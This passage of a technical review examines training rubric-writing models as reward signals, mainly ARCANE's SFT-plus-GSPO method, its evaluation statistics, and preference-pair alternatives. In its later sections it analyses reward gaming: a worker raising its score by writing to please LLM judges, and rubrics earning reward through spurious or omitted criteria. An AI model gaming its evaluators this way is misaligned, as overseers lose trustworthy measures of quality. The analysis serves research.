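Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) include a check of this kind in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their model rewrites questions so that a search system finds documents that answer them. Experts grade about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explain each grade, and the researchers turn the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they compare the rubric's scores with expert grades they had set aside. The experts do this work once to produce one rubric for a whole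 type of task, so the rubric would not include a criterion that matters only for this year's hospital report.

Having language models draft the criteria also saves time. For *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, at least three models each propose five criteria per rubric tier, and the author picks the strongest. The author has already documented each task's correct answer, key insight and common errors, which gives some protection against an omission that all the models share.

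### What the calibration theorem guarantees

Masters and colleagues train on gold rubrics, but they argue that scores, pairs or rankings would have led to the same ordering. Their support for this is a theorem about a scorer $g_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The scorer sees an instance $\mathcal{I}$, such as a task with two reports, and a fixed function $h$ converts its scores into a prediction. A label $Z$ arrives from the stakeholder, and a loss $L$ measures how far the prediction was from the label. The target $T^*$ is what a perfect prediction would be, given the true utility. For preference pairs it is

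$$T^* = \sigma\big(\beta\,(U^*(A) - U^*(B))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $\beta$ sets how consistently the stakeholder picks the better report. For scores, the target is the average score she would give.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** Training uses the same sampling procedure as later use, so the scorer has learned from the kinds of output it will have to rank.
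- **Realizability.** Some single setting of $\phi$ makes the prediction equal the target on every instance that can arise.
- **A strictly proper loss.** On each instance, the expected loss has its minimum at the target and nowhere else. If the manager picks $A$ with probability 0.75, the usual logarithmic loss averages 0.56 for a prediction of 0.75, 0.65 for 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5.

Under these assumptions, any $\phi^*$ that minimises the expected loss satisfies $h(g_{\phi^*}(\mathcal{I})) = T^*(\mathcal{I})$ on essentially every instance the sampler can draw, so the scorer orders outputs as $U^*$ does. Because the loss is proper, no scorer can achieve a lower expected loss on an instance than one that matches the target. By realizability, some scorer matches the target on every instance, so any minimiser must also match it on essentially every instance.

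This depends mainly on realizability, the assumption that some weighted sum matches the stakeholder's values exactly, which often fails. The manager from the previous section values recommendations at +0.4 when the totals are correct and −0.1 when they are wrong. Suppose half of all reports have correct totals, half have recommendations, and the two are independent. A least-squares fit to her exact utilities gives recommendations a weight of $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. Between two reports with wrong totals, the fitted sum therefore ranks the one with recommendations higher, though she prefers the one without.

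The fitted weight also depends on the reports the worker produces. If only one report in ten has correct totals, the weight becomes $0.1 \times 0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.05$. The rubric now penalises recommendations and misorders the reports with correct totals instead. The manager's preferences are the same in both cases. When a sum can't express those preferences, the reports in the data determine which pairs it gets wrong.

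The condition is harder for a rubric writer to meet, since one model has to produce a suitable rubric for every task. The experiments in *ARCANE* can't show how often a weighted sum fits what a real person values, because they use the gold rubric's own weighted sum as $U^*$, which a weighted sum can always express.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and labels that depend on true utility in the stated way. A manager who favours long reports regardless of their worth breaks the second assumption, and the scorer will learn her bias. Finally, the theorem is about fitting a scorer to labels, whereas Masters and colleagues train their rubric writer by reinforcement learning on the utility of the reports that workers produce with its rubrics. For that step they claim only that expected returns shouldn't fall by more than a small error, as long as each update is small. The theorem doesn't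 imply that this training will find the right rubric.

### Which questions are worth asking

A conversation with the manager can uncover needs that don't appear in any existing report. In decision theory, the standard measure of a question's value is how much knowing its answer $a$ improves the chosen output on average.

$$\text{Value} = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U^*(y) \mid a]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U^*(y)]$$

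Suppose there is an even chance that the stakeholder cares about the comparison with last year's budget. If she does, a report with the comparison is worth 0.9 to her and one with longer recommendations is worth 0.5. If she doesn't, they are worth 0.6 and 0.8. Without asking, the first report is the better choice, with an average value of 0.75. Asking raises the average to 0.85, so the question is worth 0.10. A question about fonts is worth nothing if the worker formats every report the same way.

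Against this value stands the trouble of answering. Masters and colleagues let their rubric writer, which they call the manager, question the stakeholder before any work begins, and charge it

$$C = \frac{\log(1 + 0.1\,n_{\text{easy}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{med}} + n_{\text{hard}})}{\log 16}$$

for the numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. One hard question costs 0.25, the same as ten easy ones, and three hard questions cost 0.5. Each further question adds less than the one before, although a busy hospital manager might well feel the opposite.

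The wording of the questions matters too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a simple baseline that asks one question at a time with graded answers, such as how important real-world examples are from 1 to 5. These questions are easy to answer, but this type of importance rating failed to change with attribute ranges in the 1995 experiments. Asking the stakeholder which of two specific improvements she would rather have gives a more usable weight. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) instead train a model to ask better questions, because earlier models that taught themselves to ask questions had trouble avoiding irrelevant ones. They report a 9.32% improvement on standard elicitation tasks.

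People often can't say what they want until they have seen some output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes participants who needed criteria to grade outputs but could find those criteria only by grading. As they graded, they added criteria for new kinds of failure and reinterpreted old ones, which the paper calls criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes this as a reason to derive scoring criteria from examples. A consultation held entirely before the work begins, as in *ARCANE*, would miss anything the manager notices only after reading a draft.

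One risk of showing her drafts is that her criteria may depend on which ones she sees. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether they had discovered what they valued or were reacting to those particular outputs. If all the drafts have clumsy charts, she may ask for three criteria about charts. Drafts from several workers would make this less likely. In a survey of 328 people about recommendation dialogues, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that neither asking about attributes nor asking about example items was enough on its own, and that the better kind of question depended on the stage of the conversation. That fits a procedure of asking, showing drafts and asking again.

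People seem willing to state their preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer them from things like chat history.

But answering questions can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, some with planted errors that broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions. They were more satisfied than the other half, but they spent less time reviewing each response (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% against 39%). They accepted 60% of faulty responses when the error concerned a topic the questions had covered, and 43% when it didn't. The study didn't test rubric approval,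 but the same thing could easily happen there. The manager's approval right after a consultation is therefore weak evidence that the rubric is right, especially on the points she was asked about.

### Simulated stakeholders

Consulting real people on every training task is expensive, so *ARCANE* has a language model play the stakeholder. Its answers are meant to be consistent with the gold rubric. This makes the conversation easier than a real one, since the manager has no such rubric and may discover her criteria halfway through.

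Simulation works much better for groups than for individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their participants, using the person's demographics and written statements of preferences and values. The simulated rankings, taken together, matched the overall human preferences among the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. For individuals the results were poor:

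| Source of the ranking | Average tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulator reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulator holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |

Random guessing would find the favourite 25% of the time. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but part of the problem is that a short profile leaves out most of what determines the favourite.

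Two other comparisons with real people support the same conclusion. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language-model judges could predict users' satisfaction with personalised research reports, and none did better than always guessing the more common answer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared AI agents' success with simulated and real users. Agents succeeded with 30.8% of real American users on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated ones, but with only 39.0% on tasks where they succeeded with about 60% of simulated users. Simulated stakeholders are therefore reasonable for teaching a model the form of a consultation, but a poor source of evidence about a particular manager's preferences.

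### Stakeholders who disagree or change their minds

When the stakeholder is an organisation, there may be no single $U^*$ to learn. Suppose three hospital executives rank three reports from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. By majority vote A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no score can match all three majority labels. Averaging the executives' rubrics always produces a consistent order, but someone has to decide how much each executive counts.

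*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, describes a procedure for collecting this evidence. The company interviews senior experts about specific AI outputs, asks which cues and comparisons led to each judgment, and turns the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to new outputs. If they keep disagreeing about one standard, the company assumes its wording is probably at fault and revises it. Disagreements that remain because reasonable people differ go to a larger group and finally to a majority vote. In the company's own test on AI news reporting, two experts reached Krippendorff's alphas (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.83 and 0.69 on source quality and 0.72 on neutrality.

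A vote gives the rubric writer a single label but hides the experts' disagreement. Keeping a separate rubric for each executive would preserve it, but whether that is worth the effort depends on how much the executives differ. In *PRISM-X*, people's first choice was a model tuned to their own past ratings in 31.8% of opening turns and a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%. After longer conversations, the difference in how often people ranked each model first was not statistically significant. However, those were general conversations, and executives with different responsibilities may disagree more about a budget.

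One person's judgments also vary over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two overall scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. An individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the change clearly exceeded measurement error. The average rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant, so despite its title, the study is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in one direction.

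The researchers' priorities seemed to change less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each of eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, counted towards the overall score. They estimated these weights for the group as a whole, so individual changes could have cancelled out. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own written preferences from two years earlier, and 92% still agreed with them, though people may be inclined to endorse their own words. If this holds for the hospital manager, her criteria and weights will stay useful for longer than her scores for particular reports.

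Zhang and colleagues also fitted a system to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 over the same period, and correcting for that rise eliminated the apparent improvement. The estimate was imprecise, so a modest real gain remains possible. The hospital can easily run the same check by including in each new batch a report that the manager has already scored. If that report's score also goes up, higher scores for the new reports don't by themselves mean that the worker has improved.

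## Training the rubric writer on the results its rubrics produce

A gold rubric covers one task, so when the hospital manager asks for a different report next quarter, the task needs a new rubric. A rubric writer is a model meant to write it without the expert. *ARCANE* (Masters et al.) trains a rubric writer in two stages. The model first imitates gold rubrics. It then writes its own rubrics, and training favours those that lead a worker to produce better output.

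The rubric writer is Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. The worker is GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model, with 40 tools for jobs such as reading files, running code and drawing charts. Only the writer changes during training. For each task, the second stage works like this:

1. The writer discusses the task with a simulated stakeholder, a language model that answers in line with the gold rubric. The conversation ends when the stakeholder has no more objections or after a fixed number of turns.
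2. From that conversation the writer produces four rubrics, which differ because it samples its words at random.
3. The worker does the task four times, each time with a different rubric in view.
4. Code and language-model judges score the four outputs against the gold rubric. Each score becomes the return (the reward) of the rubric that the worker followed.
5. An update makes the rubrics with above-average returns more probable and the others less probable.

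### Imitating gold rubrics

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text. Each example here is a synthetic conversation with a stakeholder followed by the gold rubric. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the task, $r_t$ is the next token of the example, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the writer gives it after reading everything before it. A token that the writer gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.5 adds 0.69.

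The first stage teaches the writer the format of a rubric, which is about a dozen rows, each with points and a way to check it. But the loss depends on the rubric's wording, not on the results the rubric produces. If the expert wrote "revenue totals match the source", then "total revenue agrees with the accounts" would serve the hospital manager just as well, but the writer lowers its loss only by predicting the expert's wording. Giving formatting 50 points instead of 5 would wreck the ranking, but in the loss it is an error of only a token or two. The second stage is supposed to correct this by trying the rubrics out.

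### One group of four rubrics

Suppose the four rubrics for the hospital report lead to reports with utilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so GRPO's formula gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Each return is based on a single report, and GPT-5 also samples its words at random. If two reports written from the same rubric typically differ by 0.1 in utility, the gap between the rubrics that earned 0.60 and 0.70 may be luck. Having the worker write four reports per rubric and averaging their utilities would halve the noise but require four times as many worker runs.

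The advantage also applies to the whole rubric, so if the best rubric in a group has eight helpful rows and a pointless one about fonts, the update makes the pointless row more probable too. These accidents average out over many groups, but *ARCANE*'s training run was short. It made two passes over 175 training tasks with four rubrics each, or 700 worker runs per pass. *ARCANE* gives the number of runs per update as 128 in one place and 32 in another, which means roughly 11 or 44 updates, not counting repeats of old groups.

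### How the update works

The update rule is Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba for the company's Qwen models. GSPO tracks how much more or less probable a rubric $R_k$ has become since the writer sampled it:

$$s_k = \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(R_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(R_k)}\right)^{1/n_k}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(R_k)$ is the probability the writer assigned to the rubric when it produced it, $p_{\text{new}}(R_k)$ is the probability it assigns to the same rubric now, and $n_k$ is the rubric's length in tokens. The exponent turns the change for the whole rubric into an average change per token. For example, a rubric with twelve criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each has about 210 tokens. If each token becomes 1% more probable, the whole rubric becomes about eight times more probable, but $s_k$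 is only 1.01. Without the exponent, changes in the probabilities of a few tokens could greatly change the ratio, and long rubrics would need different limits from short ones.

Training then maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(s_k \hat{A}_k,\; \text{clip}(s_k,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_k\big),$$

minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned writer. $\hat{A}_k$ is the advantage, and clipping replaces $s_k$ with the nearest limit when it leaves the allowed range. Once a good rubric's ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, raising its probability further gains nothing, so that rubric stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a bad rubric whose ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$.

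GRPO uses a separate ratio for every token to correct for the difference between the old model and the new one. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single sampled token gives too little information for this correction, so the ratios add noise that builds up over long outputs. Their method, GSPO, corrects at the level of the whole output, because the reward is also given for the whole output. They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. After each update, about 10% of the parts handling the same output changed, and the token ratios fluctuated widely. GSPO trained this model properly without the workaround that GRPO needed, and it reached better benchmark scores with the same computing power.

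It's less clear that *ARCANE* needed GSPO. Qwen3-8B is not a mixture-of-experts model, rubrics are short, and Masters and colleagues report no comparison with GRPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also found that GSPO learned almost equally well with and without the ratio as a weight, which suggests the benefit comes mainly from clipping.

Clipping probably did very little in *ARCANE*, which set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. That value is typical for GRPO's token ratios, but with the GSPO ratio, a rubric of 210 tokens would have to become about $10^{16}$ times more probable before clipping took effect. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so the upper limit takes effect once a rubric of that length is about 9% more probable than before. In *ARCANE*, the drift penalty, the low learning rate and the small number of updates must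 have limited how much the writer changed.

### Rewarding a good instruction

The return depends only on the report the worker writes, not on the score the new rubric would give that report. Training therefore rewards rubrics that work well as instructions, whereas a proxy utility has to rank finished reports correctly.

Suppose a rubric has the same nine rows as the hospital rubric but swaps two weights, so that formatting gets 20 points and revenue totals get 5. GPT-5 gets the same list of requirements and may well write the same report, in which case both rubrics get the same return. But the two rubrics score reports very differently. With the original weights, the report from the opening table, which has correct totals, beats the otherwise perfect report with wrong totals by 84 to 80, but with the weights swapped it loses by 81 to 95.

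A row can also help rank reports without being useful as an instruction. If GPT-5 always tries to match the revenue totals to the source, telling it to do so won't improve its reports. The writer gains nothing by including that row, even though it would catch the occasional report that gets the totals wrong. The writer learned to include the row by imitating the gold rubrics, and the drift penalty is the main thing that keeps it there.

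*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) shows that this kind of training can work without rubrics. It trains a small model to write advice for a larger one and rewards the advice according to the larger model's output. The advice is ordinary text with no weights or criteria. Apart from the resources needed to check a rubric, *ARCANE*'s second stage would work the same way if its writer produced such advice. Masters and colleagues didn't compare rubrics with plain advice, which would show whether the rubric format helps the worker at all.

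Rewarding a rubric for how well it works as instructions makes sense if the rubric will only guide a worker, because the reward targets what the stakeholder receives. It is a weaker choice if the rubric will also select reports or train other models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) rewards ranking directly by giving a rubric 1 if it scores the preferred output of a pair strictly higher, and 0 for a tie or a reversal.

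Rubrics can sound sensible but fail to distinguish good choices from bad ones. *ARCO* (2026), which trains rubrics alongside a multi-step agent, describes a case in which the agent should have stopped searching and answered. Because the rubric emphasized avoiding unsupported guesses, a judge using it preferred one more search. The paper attributes such errors to plausible criteria that omit the detail separating the right action from similar ones.

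### Costs and replay

Masters and colleagues also want the writer to ask few questions and to produce rubrics that are cheap to check. In their pseudo-code, the return for rubric $k$ is

$$r_k = U^*(y_k \mid x) - \lambda_{\text{clarify}}\, C_{\text{clarify}} - \lambda_{\text{compute}}\, C_{\text{compute}}(R_k),$$

with coefficients of 0.05 for questions and 0.01 for checking. One hard question has a clarification cost of 0.25, so it lowers the return by 0.0125.

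The pseudo-code holds one conversation per task and samples all four rubrics from it, so the penalty for asking questions lowers all four returns by the same 0.0125, to 0.4875, 0.5875, 0.6875 and 0.7875. The mean also falls by 0.0125, which leaves the advantages unchanged, so the penalty doesn't train the writer to ask fewer questions. Holding a separate conversation for each rubric would only partly fix this, because the ratio $s_k$ covers the rubric's tokens but not the questions. The update would still adjust the rubric instead of the conversation that led to it.

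The formula in the main text has a different problem. It subtracts both penalties outside the advantages, after the writer has produced its questions and rubrics. Subtracting a fixed number at that point doesn't change the direction of the update, so the writer wouldn't learn from either penalty. Yet Masters and colleagues report that raising either coefficient produced a steady trade-off between utility and burden. They also put the penalty for ten clarifications at about 60% of the reward, whereas with a coefficient of 0.05 the penalty for even ten hard questions is only 0.04. Their code presumably differs from both published versions of the formula.

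The checking cost does vary between rubrics, so under the pseudo-code it can affect what the writer learns. It is a logarithm of dollars and seconds, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For a rubric that takes a minute and costs ten cents to check, time contributes 42 to the sum inside the logarithm and money contributes 0.03, so in practice the checking cost measures time. It is tiny next to a difference of 0.1 in utility. But if all four reports have a utility of 0.70 and the checking costs are evenly spaced, dividing by the standard deviation turns the tiny differences in cost into advantages of −1.34 to 1.34. The writer then learns as strongly from the checking cost as it did from real differences in quality.

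The last part of the method is replay. After going through the tasks, training goes back to the groups with the lowest average returns, to give the writer more practice where its rubrics did worst. A low average can mean poor rubrics, but it can also mean a task that GPT-5 can't do whatever the rubric says. In that case the differences within the group are mostly luck, and replay makes the writer learn from them again. The pseudo-code updates the writer only inside the replay loop, so as written, the writer would learn only from the worst groups. Masters and colleagues describe replay as an extension of ordinary training, so the pseudo-code probably leaves out the ordinary update.

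### What happened on the test tasks

The test used the 44 held-out tasks. GPT-5 produced up to eight outputs for each, and the system picked one. Masters and colleagues compared four sources of guidance, with utility again measured by the gold rubric:

| Guidance for the worker | Mean utility, one output | Mean utility, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric after fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.68 |
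| Rubric after GSPO | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gold rubric is an upper bound here because it gives the worker the criteria that determine its score. With eight outputs, the rubric after GSPO closes about 70% of the gap between no rubric and the gold rubric, compared with only a third with one output.

The single-output column better measures how well the rubric works as an instruction, because the system has no other outputs to choose from. GSPO adds 0.04 to the score without a rubric, and most of the remaining gain appears only when the system can choose among several outputs. Training never rewarded that choice directly. Learning to write good instructions may also have taught the writer to rank outputs, but something else could explain the rise.

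The learned rubric may not have determined which output was chosen. The main text describes the learned rubric as scoring the outputs, but the appendix gives the primary measure as the highest true utility among them. Under that measure, the gold rubric determines which output is chosen, and the rise in score from one output to eight shows only that the worker's outputs varied. The flat score without a rubric doesn't fit this measure, because the best of eight varied outputs always beats their average. For that baseline, the untrained writer model apparently chose by its own judgment and did no better than picking at random.

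It is also unclear whether all four conditions used the same worker. Masters and colleagues state that they did, and that the worker was GPT-5 in every reported experiment, but in their discussion of limitations they describe the worker without a rubric as Qwen3. If that is right, a weaker worker accounts for some of the gap between the first row and the rest. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between fine-tuning and GSPO, which is the fairest test of the second stage.

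In that comparison, the rubric after GSPO did better on 22 of the 44 tasks, the fine-tuned one did better on 19, and they tied on three. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0182. A test that counted only wins would show no clear difference (p of about 0.38). The improvement therefore comes from a limited number of tasks on which GSPO helped a lot.

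The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Masters and colleagues report an average gain per task of 0.044, but their two means, 0.6817 and 0.7460, differ by 0.064. Over the same 44 tasks, the average gain must equal the difference between the means. Leaving out ties would make the average gain larger, so it can't explain the lower figure. The standard deviations with eight outputs are also odd, at 0.03 for both systems, supposedly across tasks. If utilities varied that little, a difference of 0.064 would have made GSPO win on nearly every task instead of half of them.

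All of this comes from one random seed. Another training run might easily produce a larger gain, or none.

### Did the rubrics rank outputs better?

To test ranking directly, Masters and colleagues had each system's rubric rank eight outputs per task and compared the order with the gold rubric's. Their measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which is common in research on search engines. *RankSHAP* (2024) credits it to a 2002 paper by Järvelin and Kekäläinen. It gives more credit for putting good items near the top:

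$$\text{NDCG@8} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} u_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{8} u_i^* / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the true utility of the output that the rubric ranks $i$-th, and $u_i^*$ is the true utility of the output that should be ranked $i$-th. First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, and eighth place 0.32. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Rubric | Mean NDCG@8 |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no conversation | 0.7998 |
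| After fine-tuning | 0.8103 |
| After GSPO | 0.8722 |

A bad ranking can still have a high NDCG, so 0.87 doesn't mean that the ranking is 87% right. Every order of the same eight outputs includes all their utilities, so even a terrible order scores high when the utilities are close together. Suppose the eight utilities are evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.8. A perfect order gives a sum of 2.57. A random order gives 2.37 on average, which is an NDCG of about 0.92, and a reversed order still scores about 0.85. With utilities like these, the best system's 0.87 in *ARCANE* would be below the average for a random order.

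*Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) therefore uses the expected score of a random order as a more realistic lower bound than zero. *AssayBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, rescales NDCG so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect order stays at 1:

$$\text{Adjusted NDCG} = \max\left(\frac{\text{NDCG} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{NDCG}_{\text{random}}},\; 0\right)$$

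The next table applies this to the score after GSPO, for three evenly spaced sets of utilities.

| Range of the eight utilities | Random order | Reversed order | 0.8722 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Masters and colleagues don't report a chance level. They treat the untrained model's 0.7998 as the lower bound, but random ordering would score about the same with the widest range in the table. Chance can be lower if many outputs fail completely. When seven outputs score zero and one succeeds, a random order averages 0.49. GPT-5 may have failed completely on some of these tasks, so the learned rubrics could be well above chance. The averages alone don't show whether they are, but anyone with the true utilities could calculate the chance level for each task.

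The comparison between systems is also uncertain, because each system ranked the outputs that its own rubrics had produced. Suppose the fine-tuned rubrics led to utilities from 0.2 to 1.0 and the GSPO rubrics to utilities from 0.4 to 0.8. Even if both systems ranked at random, NDCG would rise from 0.86 to 0.92, an increase about as large as the reported improvement of 0.062. Having every rubric rank the same eight outputs would remove the problem.

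Results on other measures were mixed. Precision among the top three outputs improved by 8.3%, but the average number of swaps needed among the top candidates fell only from 2.20 to 2.13 per task. No system got the top three completely right.

The results also varied by type of work. NDCG rose by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks and by 11.5% on content and communication. It rose by only 1.9% on data analysis and fell by 8.1% on operational tasks. Masters and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when quality is subjective and has many aspects. That would be discouraging for the hospital manager, whose report depends heavily on correct figures. But with 44 tasks spread over at least four domains, a handful of tasks could have produced these differences.

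### What the rubrics looked like

After GSPO, the rubrics still had about 12 criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each, much like the gold ones, and put about 14% more weight on quality. It is somewhat reassuring that they kept this format, since the return didn't require it. Masters and colleagues call the rubrics transparent and auditable, but they base this on counts and their own inspection, and didn't ask practitioners to read or use the rubrics.

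Masters and colleagues take their examples from the task about assigning tables to vendors. The rubric written after GSPO divides its points among the three stages almost exactly as the gold rubric does, at 6%, 52% and 42% compared with the gold rubric's 5%, 53% and 42%. Its wording is shorter, and Masters and colleagues see no loss of specificity. But one gold criterion requires plans for no-shows, power failures and last-minute changes, while the learned version requires only notes on "expected operational risks". A judge has to guess which risks those are, and a vague paragraph about risk would pass more easily.

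They also acknowledge that nothing in the training prevents the rubric writer from learning spurious criteria. If careful reports tend to have an appendix, the rubric writer might start including a criterion for appendices, although adding one doesn't improve a careless report.

### When the truth is itself a rubric

The most important limit on these results is that *ARCANE* defined "true utility" as the gold rubric's weighted sum, so the rubric writer only had to recover an additive rule that already existed. *ARCANE* never tested it on someone whose values aren't additive, like the manager who thinks recommendations do harm when the totals are wrong.

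The gold rubric is also used at every stage. The writer imitates it, the simulated stakeholder answers from it, and both the return and the test results are measured against it. The test tasks were new, but the writer could still question a simulated stakeholder with access to the gold rubric. If an expert left the comparison with last year's budget out of that rubric, nothing would prompt the simulated stakeholder to mention it. A writer that added a row for it unprompted would get no extra return, and might get less if the worker then spent less effort on the rows that the gold rubric rewards.

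The same goes for verification. Language models judge about three quarters of the gold criteria, so a worker can raise its "true" utility by writing in a way that those models score highly. Masters and colleagues name GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as the judges and say they chose them from a different model family than the worker to reduce favouritism, but OpenAI makes both judges as well as GPT-5.

The experiment supports a narrower but still useful conclusion. A small model can learn to write rubrics in the style of a group of experts, and when it can consult a simulated stakeholder, its rubrics help a much stronger worker score better by those experts' criteria.

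### Later work

Several later systems also train the rubric writer, but with different setups. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains both the worker and the writer with GRPO. Its judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score instead of checking each criterion separately. Because the worker is also being trained, its habits keep changing, whereas the writer in *ARCANE* can adapt to the habits of one fixed worker.

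*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) supports writing a new rubric for each piece of work. Its agents split a task into subtasks and write a rubric for each one. Even before any training in rubric writing, they succeeded 72.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.8% when they reused one general rubric for everything. When Kimi, a much stronger outside model, wrote and applied the rubrics, the success rate was 73.1%, which is within run-to-run noise of 72.3%. The paper also finds that training a writer to produce rubrics that spread the scores out is not enough, because the scores must agree with actual success too.

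No independent group appears to have repeated *ARCANE*'s experiment. The paper points to a code repository. Its documentation, DeepFlow Research's *Manager Agent Gym*, describes a benchmark for agents that manage workflows, and the home page doesn't mention *ARCANE* or explain how to train a rubric writer. Without the training code and the utilities of individual outputs, outsiders can't check how the system chose the best of eight, whether the clarification cost had any effect, or how much better than chance the rankings were.

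## Training the rubric writer on preference pairs

*ARCANE* rewards a rubric based on the report that a worker writes from it, which does not test whether the rubric can rank finished reports. To test this with a preference pair, a judge scores both reports with the new rubric, and the rubric passes if the report the stakeholder preferred gets the higher score. This needs no gold rubric, and no worker has to write anything during training.

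*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses this check to train the rubric writer of a system called ReVeR. If the stakeholder prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, a rubric $R$ earns

$$r(R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is valid and } S(y^+; R) > S(y^-; R) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A rubric is valid if it is well formed and the judge returns usable scores for both outputs. ReVeR divides criteria into hard rules, which the judge scores 0 or 1, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. The total $S$ is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. The second term is always below 1, so principles affect the ranking only when both outputs meet the same number of hard rules.

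Suppose the hospital manager prefers report A, which has the right revenue totals but lacks a required section, to report B, which has every section but the wrong totals. Four rubrics would fare as follows, if the judge gives the recommendations in A 70 and those in B 50:

| Rubric | Score of A | Score of B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals match; sections present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Totals match; sections present; actionable recommendations (principle) | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1 |
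| Totals match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sections present | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The manager wants everything in the first rubric, but its reward is 0 because each report breaks one rule and the scores tie. The second rubric keeps both rules and adds a principle that breaks the tie, which happens to favour the right report here. If the judge had preferred the recommendations in B, the second rubric's reward would also have been 0. The third rubric gets full reward by leaving out something the manager asked for.

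A tie and a reversal both score 0, while a principle that breaks ties at random averages 0.5 on them. This gives the rubric writer an incentive to guess. Scoring ties at 0.5 would remove it.

### Contrasting the two outputs

The simplest way to use preference pairs involves no reinforcement learning. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a task, two answers and a label marking the preferred one, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. The same model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and they keep the rubric in their dataset only if the model picks the preferred answer. The dataset covers about 35,700 tasks.

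The researchers then fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-8B to write these rubrics from the task alone, and a second copy to pick the better of two answers using a rubric. Together, the two models pick the preferred answer 70.1% of the time on average across ten test sets, compared with 57.7% for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning in both roles. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better rubrics and how much from a better judge.

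*OpenRubrics* used two existing reward models, rather than people, to rank the answers for the science and medical tasks, so the rubrics for those tasks explain the reward models' rankings.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, add a step before the writing. A large teacher model first examines each answer on the dimensions that matter for the task, such as logic or safety, and has to quote the passage behind each finding. It then turns the differences between the two analyses into a short rubric, which has to pass the same kind of filter. The researchers train Qwen3-8B on rubrics for 3,000 pairs and give its rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge:

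| Judge's guidance | Average accuracy, three benchmarks |
|---|---|
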